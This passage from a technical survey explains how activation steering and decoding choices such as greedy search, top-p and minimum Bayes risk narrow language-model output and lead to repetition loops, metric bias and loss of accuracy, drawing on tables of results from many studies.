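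According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model began to mention the bridge in most of its replies. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, the developer Simon Willison described asking it for names for a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", because of the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables".

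These replies are fluent and keep to the form the user requested. The love story, for example, has a lover and an obstacle. Counting repeated phrases would reveal little wrong with any of them, although a user who asked ten questions would soon notice the problem. A handful of amusing examples doesn't show how often the model strayed or what happened at other strengths.

### What happens to each word as the strength grows

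Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically how λ changes the next-token distribution. They used a simplified model that turns activations into logits in one linear step and has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. For each token w, let M(w) be the average of ln p(w) after texts with the property minus the same average after texts without it. Adding λs to the activation then adds λ · M(w) to the token's logit, up to a constant that is the same for all tokens, so the steered distribution is

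p′(w) = p(w) · exp(λ · M(w)) / Z.

This is the reweighting rule from the last section with M(w) in place of the cosine similarity. As before, a token gains probability only while its M is above the current average. That average keeps rising, so most tokens become more likely, peak, and then become less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that words outside the target concept peak before words that belong to it. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, and they eventually have all of it.

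Suppose "sea" is 20 times as likely after texts about the sea as after other texts, "boat" is 10 times as likely, and "the" is equally likely after both. The table shows how much steering multiplies the odds of "sea" against "boat" and against "the".

| λ | "sea" against "the" | "sea" against "boat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 32 |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 1,000 |

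As steering strength increases, topic words overwhelm grammatical words long before one topic word overwhelms the others. In this model, a text should therefore first turn into a jumble of words about the sea and become "sea sea sea" only at higher strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the range between too little and too much steering a "sweet spot", where the target words are likely but the probability is not yet concentrated on a few of them. Its position depends on the text so far, which is an argument for adjusting λ during generation.

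Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that every concept is a separate set of words and that every context contains words from only one concept. They call this simplification unrealistic, but they checked their predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to modern ones.

In real models, the layers after the intervention rescale each activation to a standard length before using it, as *Angular Steering* (2025) describes. If the added vector is as long as the original activation and at right angles to it, the rescaled result has a cosine of 0.71 to the steering vector. If the added vector is ten times as long, the cosine is 0.995, and the model's own information about the text accounts for only a tenth of the length. At an extreme strength, the later layers receive almost no information about the text, so the next-token distribution should be almost the same at every step. Greedy decoding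 would then repeat one token forever, and sampling would draw words at random from a fixed list.

### Steering summaries toward a topic

Braun and colleagues tested the method on a realistic task by steering summaries of three kinds of text: short chat conversations (SAMSum), news articles (NEWTS) and scientific papers of about 6,000 tokens. They used thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and usually 250 texts per setting. The steering strengths were 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2 and ±5.

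For comparison, they also prompted the models to focus on the topic. The next table gives the results for the smallest Llama model on news articles. The topic score measures how much a summary uses the topic's typical words, and the sentiment score runs from −1 to 1.

| Method | Topic score | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, λ = −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 |
| Steering, λ = −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Prompt against the property | 0.13 | −0.30 |
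| Neutral prompt | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Prompt for the property | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Steering, λ = 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Steering, λ = 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Steering at λ = 1 moved the summaries toward the topic no more than a sentence in the prompt did. It had a larger effect than the prompt only at λ = 2, which is close to the usable limit, because summary quality fell substantially in all the models beyond a strength of 2 in either direction. In larger models, prompting worked about as well as steering, and prompting hardly affected quality in models of any size.

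The summaries got worse in two stages. First, the models made up facts that suited the steering. When Braun and colleagues steered toward positive sentiment, for example, the models added happy events that weren't in the article. At higher strengths, the models repeated words closely associated with the steering vector. The made-up facts are easy to miss because they can be fluent and don't show up in counts of repeated phrases.

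Braun and colleagues tested no steering strengths (λ) between 2 and 5, so for most properties repetition could set in anywhere in that range. It set in earlier for toxicity, which the models' developers had trained them to avoid. Llama 8B produced no toxic summaries until λ = 2, and by then its text had already deteriorated badly. Strong steering often ended in loops of toxic words. Larger models' text deteriorated less under strong steering than smaller models' text.

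The topic score rose with every increase in λ up to 2, but at λ = 5 it fell along with the quality of the text. That could not happen at a single step under the token bonus, where the average similarity can only rise. Designers can therefore use a falling topic score as a sign of over-optimisation here, but it appears only after the text has already got worse. All three topic measures fell, including the share of tokens on a topic word list, so the broken summaries probably contained many tokens that weren't on the list, even if the vector favoured them.

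Combining steering with a prompt gave the strongest control. With Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 plus a prompt moved the average sentiment by about as much as a strength of 1.5 alone. The combination also did more damage than steering alone at the same strength. Summaries from one Qwen model steered toward topics deteriorated beyond a strength of 1. Braun and colleagues still consider moderate steering with a prompt the best compromise, and their figures support this as long as the strength stays small. However, they relied on automatic scores, which they checked against another language model's judgements rather than people's.

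They also tried switching the steering off when it was no longer needed. At each token, the program projected the current activation onto the line between the two centroids and added nothing if the projection already lay beyond μ₊. Like the expiring bonus in Keyword2Text, this degraded the text less, but it also weakened control for most properties. The differences were mostly small.

### Loops, cut-off sentences and early steering

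*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, examines failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when it is steered toward and away from seven behaviours relevant to AI alignment. It distinguishes repetition collapse from truncation collapse and gives a quantitative criterion for each.

*Agent MechSuits* (2026), another study of steered models, gives an example of such criteria. Its judge, a language model, flags repetition if the same sentence or phrase occurs at least three times with no more than minor changes, and truncation if the output breaks off mid-sentence and no complete sentence follows. Paraphrases, contradictions and incoherence don't count. Under this definition, none of the Golden Gate Claude replies described above would count as a collapse.

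In the ICML study, collapse could be abrupt, and how easily it occurred depended on both the behaviour and the direction of steering. The mathematical model above may explain why direction matters. Positive steering concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest M, and negative steering on those with the lowest. These two groups of tokens need not dominate the output at the same steering strength. Truncation may have a similar cause. The end-of-text marker is also a token, so a vector that favours it could make the model stop mid-sentence. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

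Because of this asymmetry, a designer who finds that λ = 2 is safe for one behaviour can't assume that it is safe for another, or that λ = −2 is safe for the same behaviour.

The study also found that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the steering effective. This may be because the first words establish the behaviour and the model, which always continues the text so far, then maintains it without further steering. The intervention in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) can also cover either an opening stretch or the whole text.

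*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports the same general pattern for three other goals: less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. As the strength increased, the desired effect levelled off, but perplexity and repetition got sharply worse beyond a certain point. The paper argues that steering makes the model's preferred continuations less likely, so the model may return to phrases it has already used. The levelling off matters for choosing λ, because the last increase in strength adds very little to the desired effect and worsens perplexity and repetition the most.

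### Auto Steer and the cost in accuracy

Repetition and truncation are easy to see. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) asked whether steered models also give worse answers. They tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, such as "be funny", and the tool generates contrasting examples, looks for features in the model's activations that distinguish them, and sets those features to new values.

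The evaluation combined 14 behaviours with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B had to explain their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o-mini then gave each response two scores out of 5, one for coherence and one for how well it showed the desired behaviour.

| Method | Behaviour (8B) | Coherence (8B) | Accuracy (8B) | Behaviour (70B) | Coherence (70B) | Accuracy (70B) |
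|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Auto Steer and prompt | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than a prompt did, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and its coherence by about half. The larger model lost less, and prompting again did no harm.

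Accuracy varied widely between behaviours. The small model kept an accuracy of about 61% when Auto Steer made it concise or diplomatic, styles that suit exam questions. Its accuracy fell to 32% for humour and to 25% for an educational tone, the level expected from guessing among four options. Sprejer and colleagues counted responses without a properly marked answer as wrong, and these were usually incoherent. Part of the drop therefore came from text that broke down before reaching an answer, and may not reflect a loss of the knowledge needed to answer correctly.

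Adding a prompt looks worse here than in the summarisation study, where it gave the best compromise, probably because the steering strength differed. Braun and colleagues varied the strength, λ, and recommended moderate values, while Sprejer and colleagues used the settings that Auto Steer chose. Sprejer and colleagues' figures show what a user of the tool would have got, but they don't show whether weaker steering would have kept most of the behaviour with fewer side effects.

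### Steering away from repetition

If a vector can cause repetition, subtracting a suitable one should reduce it. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on a continuous diffusion model, which works on all positions at once rather than writing from left to right. The model starts with random noise in the embedding space, removes some of it in each of 64 steps, and turns the result into words at the end. At every step it also receives its own previous estimate of the finished text.

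This feedback caused repetition. Repetition increased as the researchers scaled the feedback from zero to full strength, and a model trained without it hardly repeated itself. To find the direction responsible, they generated 4,096 texts and selected the most and least repetitive quarters. They averaged the feedback in each group and subtracted one average from the other, as in Contrastive Activation Addition. During generation, they subtracted the resulting vector from the feedback at every step.

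At a strength of 0.5, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 7.28% to 4.48%, and a score for grammar stayed the same. The share of texts with more repetition than 95% of a set of BBC articles fell from 90% to 74%, so most texts were still unusually repetitive. The method also worked on two other diffusion models. Random vectors did not reliably have this effect, so the direction mattered, not just the disturbance. (Perplexity would have hidden the improvement, because it was lowest for the most repetitive texts.)

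As steering strength increased, the set of texts as a whole got worse first, while individual texts were still improving. At still higher strengths, the individual texts also got worse and the repetition returned. Designers therefore cannot assume that steering more strongly away from repetition will always reduce it.

### Why strong steering causes collapse

Braun and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes activations outside the range that occurred in training, so the later layers can't process them properly. *A Coin Flip Per Token* gives a similar account. Alternatively, the later layers may be working properly, but the added vector dominates the rest of the activation, so the same few words become the most likely at every step regardless of the text. Both explanations predict that stronger steering does more damage, so that fact alone can't distinguish between them.

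An activation can leave its usual range in length or in direction. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts such as sentiment or toxicity from activations. The classifiers did almost as well without any differences in length but close to chance with length alone, so the concept is encoded in the direction.

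They then turned activations to a fixed cosine with the steering vector and varied only the length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer than the original gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. The extra length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. If unusual length were the problem, the original length should have given the lowest perplexity. They tried no increase above 20%, so the best length may be greater.

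This is good evidence against the idea that steered activations cause trouble because they are too long. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that when the total length is fixed, a strong concept leaves too little room for other information, which is closer to the idea of a dominant direction. But they measured perplexity on Wikipedia passages, not on the models' own output, so the result concerns general damage to the models' predictions rather than loops specifically.

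The content of the broken texts supports the same conclusion. Braun and colleagues saw words strongly associated with the steering vector, as the mathematical model predicts. If the later layers had merely malfunctioned, they could have produced any kind of nonsense. The asymmetry between positive and negative steering also fits, since both move the activation by the same distance, although one may start closer to the edge of the usual range.

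Models can also collapse without an added vector or the extreme activations it creates. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies features, mostly in the middle and final layers of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, that induce repetition when the researchers activate them. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) reports that damping the directions that reinforce themselves during ordinary generation kept 4,000-token texts more varied in three recent models.

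The rebound in the diffusion model is harder to interpret. Repetition returned even though the researchers had subtracted the direction, so too much of that direction can't explain all repetition. The rebound could have occurred because a large subtraction makes the opposite direction dominant, or because it produces unusual activations.

Dominance better explains what the collapsed text contains, but it doesn't rule out a malfunction, because activations that consist mostly of one concept are rare in training. Comparing concept vectors with random vectors of the same length would help separate the two explanations. If the random vectors broke the text just as quickly, unusual activations would be enough to explain the breakdown. If they did much less harm, the concept itself would have to be responsible.

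## Choosing the most probable or the most typical text

Centroids and concept vectors are targets that a designer supplies. A decoder can also work without such a target, by favouring text to which the model gives a high probability or text that resembles the model's other answers to the same request. Either preference can narrow what the model writes, but the preference for high probability is the main cause of loops.

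### The model's own probability

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding and beam search look for texts with a high probability. The reasoning is that a model of human writing gives a well-formed sentence a much higher probability than a scrambled one, so the best sentences should be among the most probable.

Holtzman and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, which continued 5,000 openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with three or more repeats of a phrase at least two tokens long. (Top-k sampling, in the table below, draws only from the k most probable tokens.)

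| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Among the sampling methods, loops become more common as perplexity falls. Beam search seems to produce fewer loops than greedy decoding at about the same perplexity, but Holtzman and colleagues attribute the decline in loops at larger beam widths mostly to shorter texts. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so short texts have an advantage, and a wider beam finds more of them. At widths of 64 and above, beam search with GPT-2 favoured ending the text immediately after the opening.

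A better search for the most probable text wouldn't help, because human text isn't the most probable. At the perplexities in the table, 200 tokens of greedy output are about 10¹⁸³ times as probable as 200 tokens of human writing.

A biased coin shows how the most probable outcome can be unlike a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many mixed sequences that nobody is ever likely to see 100 heads. Sampling from a language model produces text comparable to the mixed sequences, while maximisation searches for text comparable to the 100 heads.

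The coin example explains why the most probable text is untypical, even for a perfect model of human writing. A language model's most probable text is so often a loop, rather than a string of clichés, because the model also tends to make a phrase more probable each time it recurs.

Holtzman and colleagues also compared probabilities token by token. In human text, the probability varies and rarely stays high for several tokens in a row before the writer chooses a less predictable, more informative word. In a repetition loop, nearly every token has a probability close to 1. They conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so a good writer keeps departing from what the reader could have guessed. If so, a decoder that always picks the most probable token removes much of what makes a text worth reading.

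### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how the quality of text varies with its probability. They selected 100 continuations with widely different probabilities and had crowdworkers rate them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". The ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the researchers call the likelihood trap.

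In one of the paper's examples, the opening is about the Atlanta Falcons. A continuation at −14 copies the opening word for word, and one at −74 is a reasonable sentence about the team. In another example, the opening is about a company's phone menu, and a continuation at −229 is a string of invented names and broken words.

The curve is the clearest illustration of over-optimisation in this literature, but each point is an average over only five sentences, so the location of the peak is approximate. That location is also specific to GPT-2 and to short continuations, since a text's log probability falls with every added token.

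One possible remedy is to favour probable texts while stopping short of the most probable. Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that does this by sampling whole texts with a preference for probable ones and discarding any above a probability cutoff. In over 38,000 paired ratings of almost 10,000 samples, it did worse than temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, which were tested at five settings each.

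One reason may be the cutoff, which was the same for every opening and removed almost no samples for some openings but nearly half for others. Zhang and colleagues also paired texts of equal total probability, and raters clearly preferred those sampled at temperature 0.7 to those from plain sampling. Probability is therefore an incomplete proxy for quality, even in the range where raising it still helps. The difference may depend on whether a text's probability is spread fairly evenly over its tokens or includes a few very unlikely ones. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the danger of the tail described earlier.

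The large experiment also showed that the choice of decoder hardly matters as long as the output stays varied. The three methods differed noticeably only at low entropy, where top-p did best and temperature sampling did worst.

### Greedy decoding on a newer model

Holtzman and colleagues predicted that larger models trained with the same word-by-word objective would be unlikely to solve the problem. A result from Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, supports this prediction. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, Zheng and Li (2026) report that 35.84% of the model's four-token sequences were repeats when it used greedy decoding on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Welleck and colleagues' 2019 model had a rate of 44.2% on similar articles, though the difference could mean little because the texts may differ in length. Both rates are far above the 0.6% for human text. Qwen3-8B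 has 8 billion parameters, so its result can't show how often the much larger systems of 2026 repeat themselves, and their developers rarely publish such figures.

Zheng and Li reduced the repetition by moving away from the most probable token. At each step, their method compares the model's prediction with a second one made without the latest token, and gives a bonus to tokens that the latest token made more likely. With a moderate bonus, the rate fell to 20.43%. The method probably works because the pattern in a loop already determines what comes next, so the latest token adds little and the repeated phrase gets little bonus.

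### Consensus and the centroid of the samples

The other proxy is agreement. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which researchers use mostly for translation, draws n texts y₁, …, yₙ from the model and returns the text yᵢ with the highest value of

(1/n) · Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where u is a measure of similarity and the sum runs over all the samples. "Risk" is the expected loss from giving the wrong answer. Nobody knows the right answer, so the other samples stand in for it, and the safest choice is the text that would be least wrong if any of them turned out to be right.

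With embeddings, this is the selection of the text nearest a semantic centroid. Let eᵢ be the embedding of yᵢ, scaled to length one, and let u be the dot product. Since the dot product of eᵢ with a sum is the sum of the dot products,

(1/n) · Σⱼ eᵢ · eⱼ = eᵢ · c, where c = (1/n) · Σⱼ eⱼ.

The vector c is the centroid of all the samples. The squared distance from eᵢ to it is

|eᵢ − c|² = 1 + |c|² − 2 eᵢ · c.

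The first two terms are the same for every candidate, so the text with the highest average similarity is also closest to the centroid. The centroid is the same kind of target as in token steering, but the model's own answers define it, and the program uses it only to choose between finished texts.

For other measures of similarity, the equivalence is approximate. In *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024) compared each candidate with the average of all samples instead of with every sample separately. They used COMET, a nonlinear neural network that predicts human ratings of translations. With 1,024 samples, scoring time fell from 23.1 to 1.1 seconds per passage, and quality on a different metric hardly changed (from 74.93 to 74.67).

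### Narrowing without loops

Unlike token steering, consensus can only return a text that the model wrote by itself. As *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) points out, the result can therefore be no better than the lowest-risk text in the pool. It also can't be worse than the highest-risk one. If 0.36% of samples loop, as with top-p in the table above, a pool of 20 contains a loop in at most 7% of cases. To be chosen, the loop would still have to resemble the other samples more than any normal text does. Consensus therefore poses a serious risk of returning loops only if the model already loops often.

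Consensus selection, which picks the text most similar on average to the others in a pool, removes variety between texts, though each text may be excellent by itself. Suppose 40% of a model's short stories are about a lighthouse, and six other subjects account for 10% each. Two stories on the same subject have a similarity of 0.8, and two on different subjects 0.2. In a large pool, the average similarity of a lighthouse story is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and that of any other story is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. A user who asks for a story 100 times gets about 40 lighthouse stories from plain sampling and practically 100 from consensus selection.

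Choosing by consensus should also reduce variety across different prompts. If an unusual tone or structure is in the minority for each prompt, consensus discards it every time, and the whole collection becomes more uniform than the model's ordinary output. This follows from the rule, but nobody seems to have measured how strong the effect is. In response, developers of the software library *mbrs* (2024) have added a variant that selects a diverse set of texts.

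Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues (2024), in *Centroid-Based Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, describe a related weakness in plain consensus, which can make a biased choice when the candidates form several clusters because it counts every sample equally. They grouped the samples by meaning and compared each candidate with the centroid of every group, weighting the groups equally. In the story example, seven such centroids would cancel the lighthouse's advantage. For translations that came from several systems, using a single centroid scored 0.5 points lower than plain consensus, while using 16 or more scored higher. However, Deguchi and colleagues used COMET both to select the translations and to judge them, so it is hard to tell how much better the translations really were.

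### Metric bias

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations of each passage from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, selected one by consensus under various metrics, and scored the chosen translation with every metric. Of these metrics, MetricX, COMET and BLEURT are neural networks, while chrF counts shared sequences of characters. Higher scores are better on all of them except MetricX, where lower is better.

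| Selection by | MetricX | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (greedy decoding) | 1.58 | 85.2 | 77.3 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | 0.656 | 84.9 | 76.6 | 50.3 |
| COMET | 1.40 | 87.4 | 78.1 | 55.3 |
| BLEURT | 1.35 | 85.5 | 82.3 | 53.2 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 85.7 | 77.8 | 58.6 |

Every metric gives its best score to the translations selected using that metric. Selecting with MetricX cut the MetricX error score by more than half, but the other three metrics in the table rated the same translations worse than greedy output.

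Results were less favourable under professional-style error marking than under the neural metrics. Raters marked mistakes in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and consensus under a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. For Chinese to English, selection by MetricX was significantly worse.

In one passage, a customer phones to ask whether a parcel has been sent, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go in the afternoon. MetricX selected a fluent translation with a serious error, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that a metric that compares samples only with each other, not with the original, will favour a fluent mistake that many samples share.

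Earlier studies had found that people preferred consensus translations. Kovacs and colleagues think their result differs because models have improved. Raters judged Gemini's greedy translations better than the professional reference translations, especially in fluency, so consensus could add little fluency, and the loss of accuracy now outweighed that gain. If they are right, a proxy that helped a weak model can harm a strong one even when the program optimises it no harder.

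When the program ranked the samples under many metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, raters found the result significantly better than greedy decoding. This is probably because each metric misses different errors, so few bad translations score well on all of them.

Evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection is not enough to avoid the bias. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used COMET to select among 20 English-to-Chinese translations. COMET rose from 87.22 to 88.38, while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. On individual sentences, a third of the changes improved one metric and worsened the other. Metrics that correlate with COMET also gave the selected translations inflated scores, so selecting with COMET and evaluating with BLEURT still inflates the result. The same happens when a language model is the judge. Selecting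 with Prometheus 2 raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered both COMET and chrF.

Researchers have since become more careful. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one metric, evaluates them with five others, and adds human ratings for one language pair. The human ratings matter most because some of the five are neural metrics of the kind Pombal and colleagues warn about.

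### Tasks with one right answer

Both proxies work much better when the request leaves little freedom. Holtzman and colleagues note that repetition is a smaller problem in translation, although very wide beams cause problems there too. In Vamvas and Sennrich's experiment, plain translation models scored 70.25 on BLEURT with sampling, 73.17 with beam search and 74.93 with consensus under COMET. Metric bias may explain part of the consensus score, because COMET and BLEURT are related, but it can't explain the gain from beam search, which uses neither metric.

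Greedy decoding can also be a good choice for mathematics. With greedy decoding, the same Qwen3-8B that repeated over a third of its four-token sequences on Wikipedia text solved 90.67% of the school problems in GSM8K. The bonus that cut repetition to 20.43% did not change this score. Zheng and Li did not try sampling, so the result shows that greedy decoding did little harm here, but not that it was the best method.

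*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the consensus choice approaches the best possible one at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the remaining gap. In several cases this is faster than the rate for a decoder that picks the most probable text. However, the theorem defines "best" by the chosen measure of similarity, so it does not show that the method avoids metric bias.

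The effect of consensus depends heavily on the task, even when the probabilities are the same as in the story example. Suppose a model gets a sum right 40% of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10% of the time. If the similarity is 1 when two final answers are equal and 0 otherwise, consensus becomes a majority vote. With a large pool, the vote raises the accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%, by the same mechanism that filled the collection with lighthouses. This improvement depends on the errors being scattered. If the model makes one particular mistake 40% of the time and is right only 10% of the time, consensus returns that mistake on almost every run, and drawing more samples makes that outcome more certain.

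## How a narrowed text becomes a loop, and why it cannot leave

A language model bases each new token on all the text so far, including what it has just written, and it gives a phrase that has occurred once a higher probability of occurring again. Steering and greedy decoding make a first repetition likely, and each repetition makes the next more likely. Common sampling settings can then exclude every token that would break the loop.

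### From a narrow topic to a repeated phrase

The invented example about the sea roughly shows how narrowing leads to a first repetition. Without steering, two independent draws had a 0.28 probability of picking the same word. If every position offered the same five words, two four-word stretches would match with a probability of 0.28⁴, or 0.6%. This rises to 7% at λ = 10 and 69% at λ = 20. Real sentences aren't independent draws, but a smaller choice of words makes accidental matches more common there too.

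Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, describe a case in which narrowing preceded the loop. A reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, had to divide twelve letters into six alphabetically sorted pairs and work out a probability. It counted the possible pairings correctly. It then kept deriving the fact that each pair is sorted, in different words, and finally repeated one statement of that fact until it reached its token limit.

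### Self-reinforcement

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, named the feedback the self-reinforcement effect and measured it. They compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times and fed the result to a model with 750 million parameters.

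After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the token probabilities had risen. They kept rising almost steadily with further copies and then levelled off. The random strings showed the effect too, so a sentence doesn't have to make sense for the model to copy it. Sentences that started out more probable gained probability faster and levelled off at higher values. This makes greedy decoding especially vulnerable to repetition, since it produces highly probable sentences.

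The effect persists in newer models. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the logit of a typical token's probability was between 6 (a probability of 99.75%) and 18, depending on the model. Researchers usually attribute this copying to induction heads, parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and predict whatever followed them. Copying is often useful, since a name should be written the same way throughout an article.

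Training can weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues trained their model further on artificially repeated sentences to give each new copy about half the probability of the previous one. With greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-token sequences fell from 44.2% to 22.0%, and perplexity improved slightly. Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood training also reduced repetition, but models trained that way still gave each new copy a higher probability than the last.

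Whether a loop starts can depend on one or two tokens. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens there with other highly probable ones and let the model continue. The share of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% with greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling. The greedy result is better evidence, because a sampled text might have avoided the loop on a second attempt anyway. The start of a loop can only be identified after the loop has formed, so this method can't prevent one while the model is writing. Lee and colleagues therefore used the corrected texts as training data.

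### Why reasoning models return to the same step

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues, but something else must first bring the model back to the same step. Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37%.

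OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained on solutions written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher looped in 4%. A perfect imitation would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in learning. Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they removed some of a model's parameters and briefly retrained it, its repetition rate under greedy decoding rose from 26.6% to over 63%.

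Pipis and colleagues propose two ways in which such errors cause loops, the first of which is risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher restates a known fact with probability p and otherwise takes the correct next step, and that the student can't tell the correct step from n − 1 others. The student can do no better than give each of the n candidates a probability of (1 − p)/n, while restating keeps probability p. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each candidate gets 0.14, so greedy decoding restates the fact every time, although the teacher moves on 70% of the time.

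They tested this on a small Transformer trained to navigate a network of paths. It had to choose one of five branches and could always go back to the start. With greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the fork, and it reached the goal in 5% of cases, compared with 20% for picking a branch at random.

The other mechanism is that small errors persist. In a second version of the puzzle, the branch taken in the training data was random, so the model should have rated all five equally likely. But it ranked the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits to the fork. It also ranked the same branch second 60% of the time, even though greedy decoding never took the second-ranked branch, so the model's earlier moves can't be the only reason the ranking persisted.

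The puzzle also suggests that self-reinforcement can come from loops in the training data. When Pipis and colleagues made one training example in a thousand a pure loop, the probability of going back rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, it stayed roughly constant. Web text contains some long repetitions, so large models could learn self-reinforcement in the same way, but a result from one small model can't show that they do.

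Raising the temperature reduces looping in both the puzzle and the real models, but does not fix the errors. In a version of the puzzle with a hard choice at the fork, the model's routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

### How top-p removes the exit

Chen and Wang start with a text that is already in a loop and ask how likely the loop is to end. While the text stays in the loop, its next tokens are known in advance, so a program can feed the repeated text to the model and read off the probability q of continuing the loop at each position. The probability that the loop lasts m more copies is the product of the q values at every position in those copies. If a ten-token loop has q = 0.99 throughout, the chance that it lasts one more copy is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, and the chance that it lasts twenty is 13%. With q = 0.9999, the chance that it lasts twenty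 is 98%.

With plain sampling, q is always below 1, so there is some chance of escape. Top-p sampling can remove that chance. Let π be the threshold, previously called p, and assume it is above one half, as it usually is. If q is below π, at least one other token is allowed. If q is at least π, the loop token is the only one allowed, so the decoder must pick it. Chen and Wang call a position locked when this happens. A loop becomes inescapable when every position in it is locked and stays locked.

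Each model was tested on 150 repeated spans, including sentences and pieces of code. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the spans, depending on the model, were locked at every position through the last ten repetitions measured, compared with none under plain sampling. Half of the sentences became fully locked after between 5 and 71 repetitions. These repetitions were forced on the models, so the percentages describe loops that have already lasted a while, not how often loops arise.

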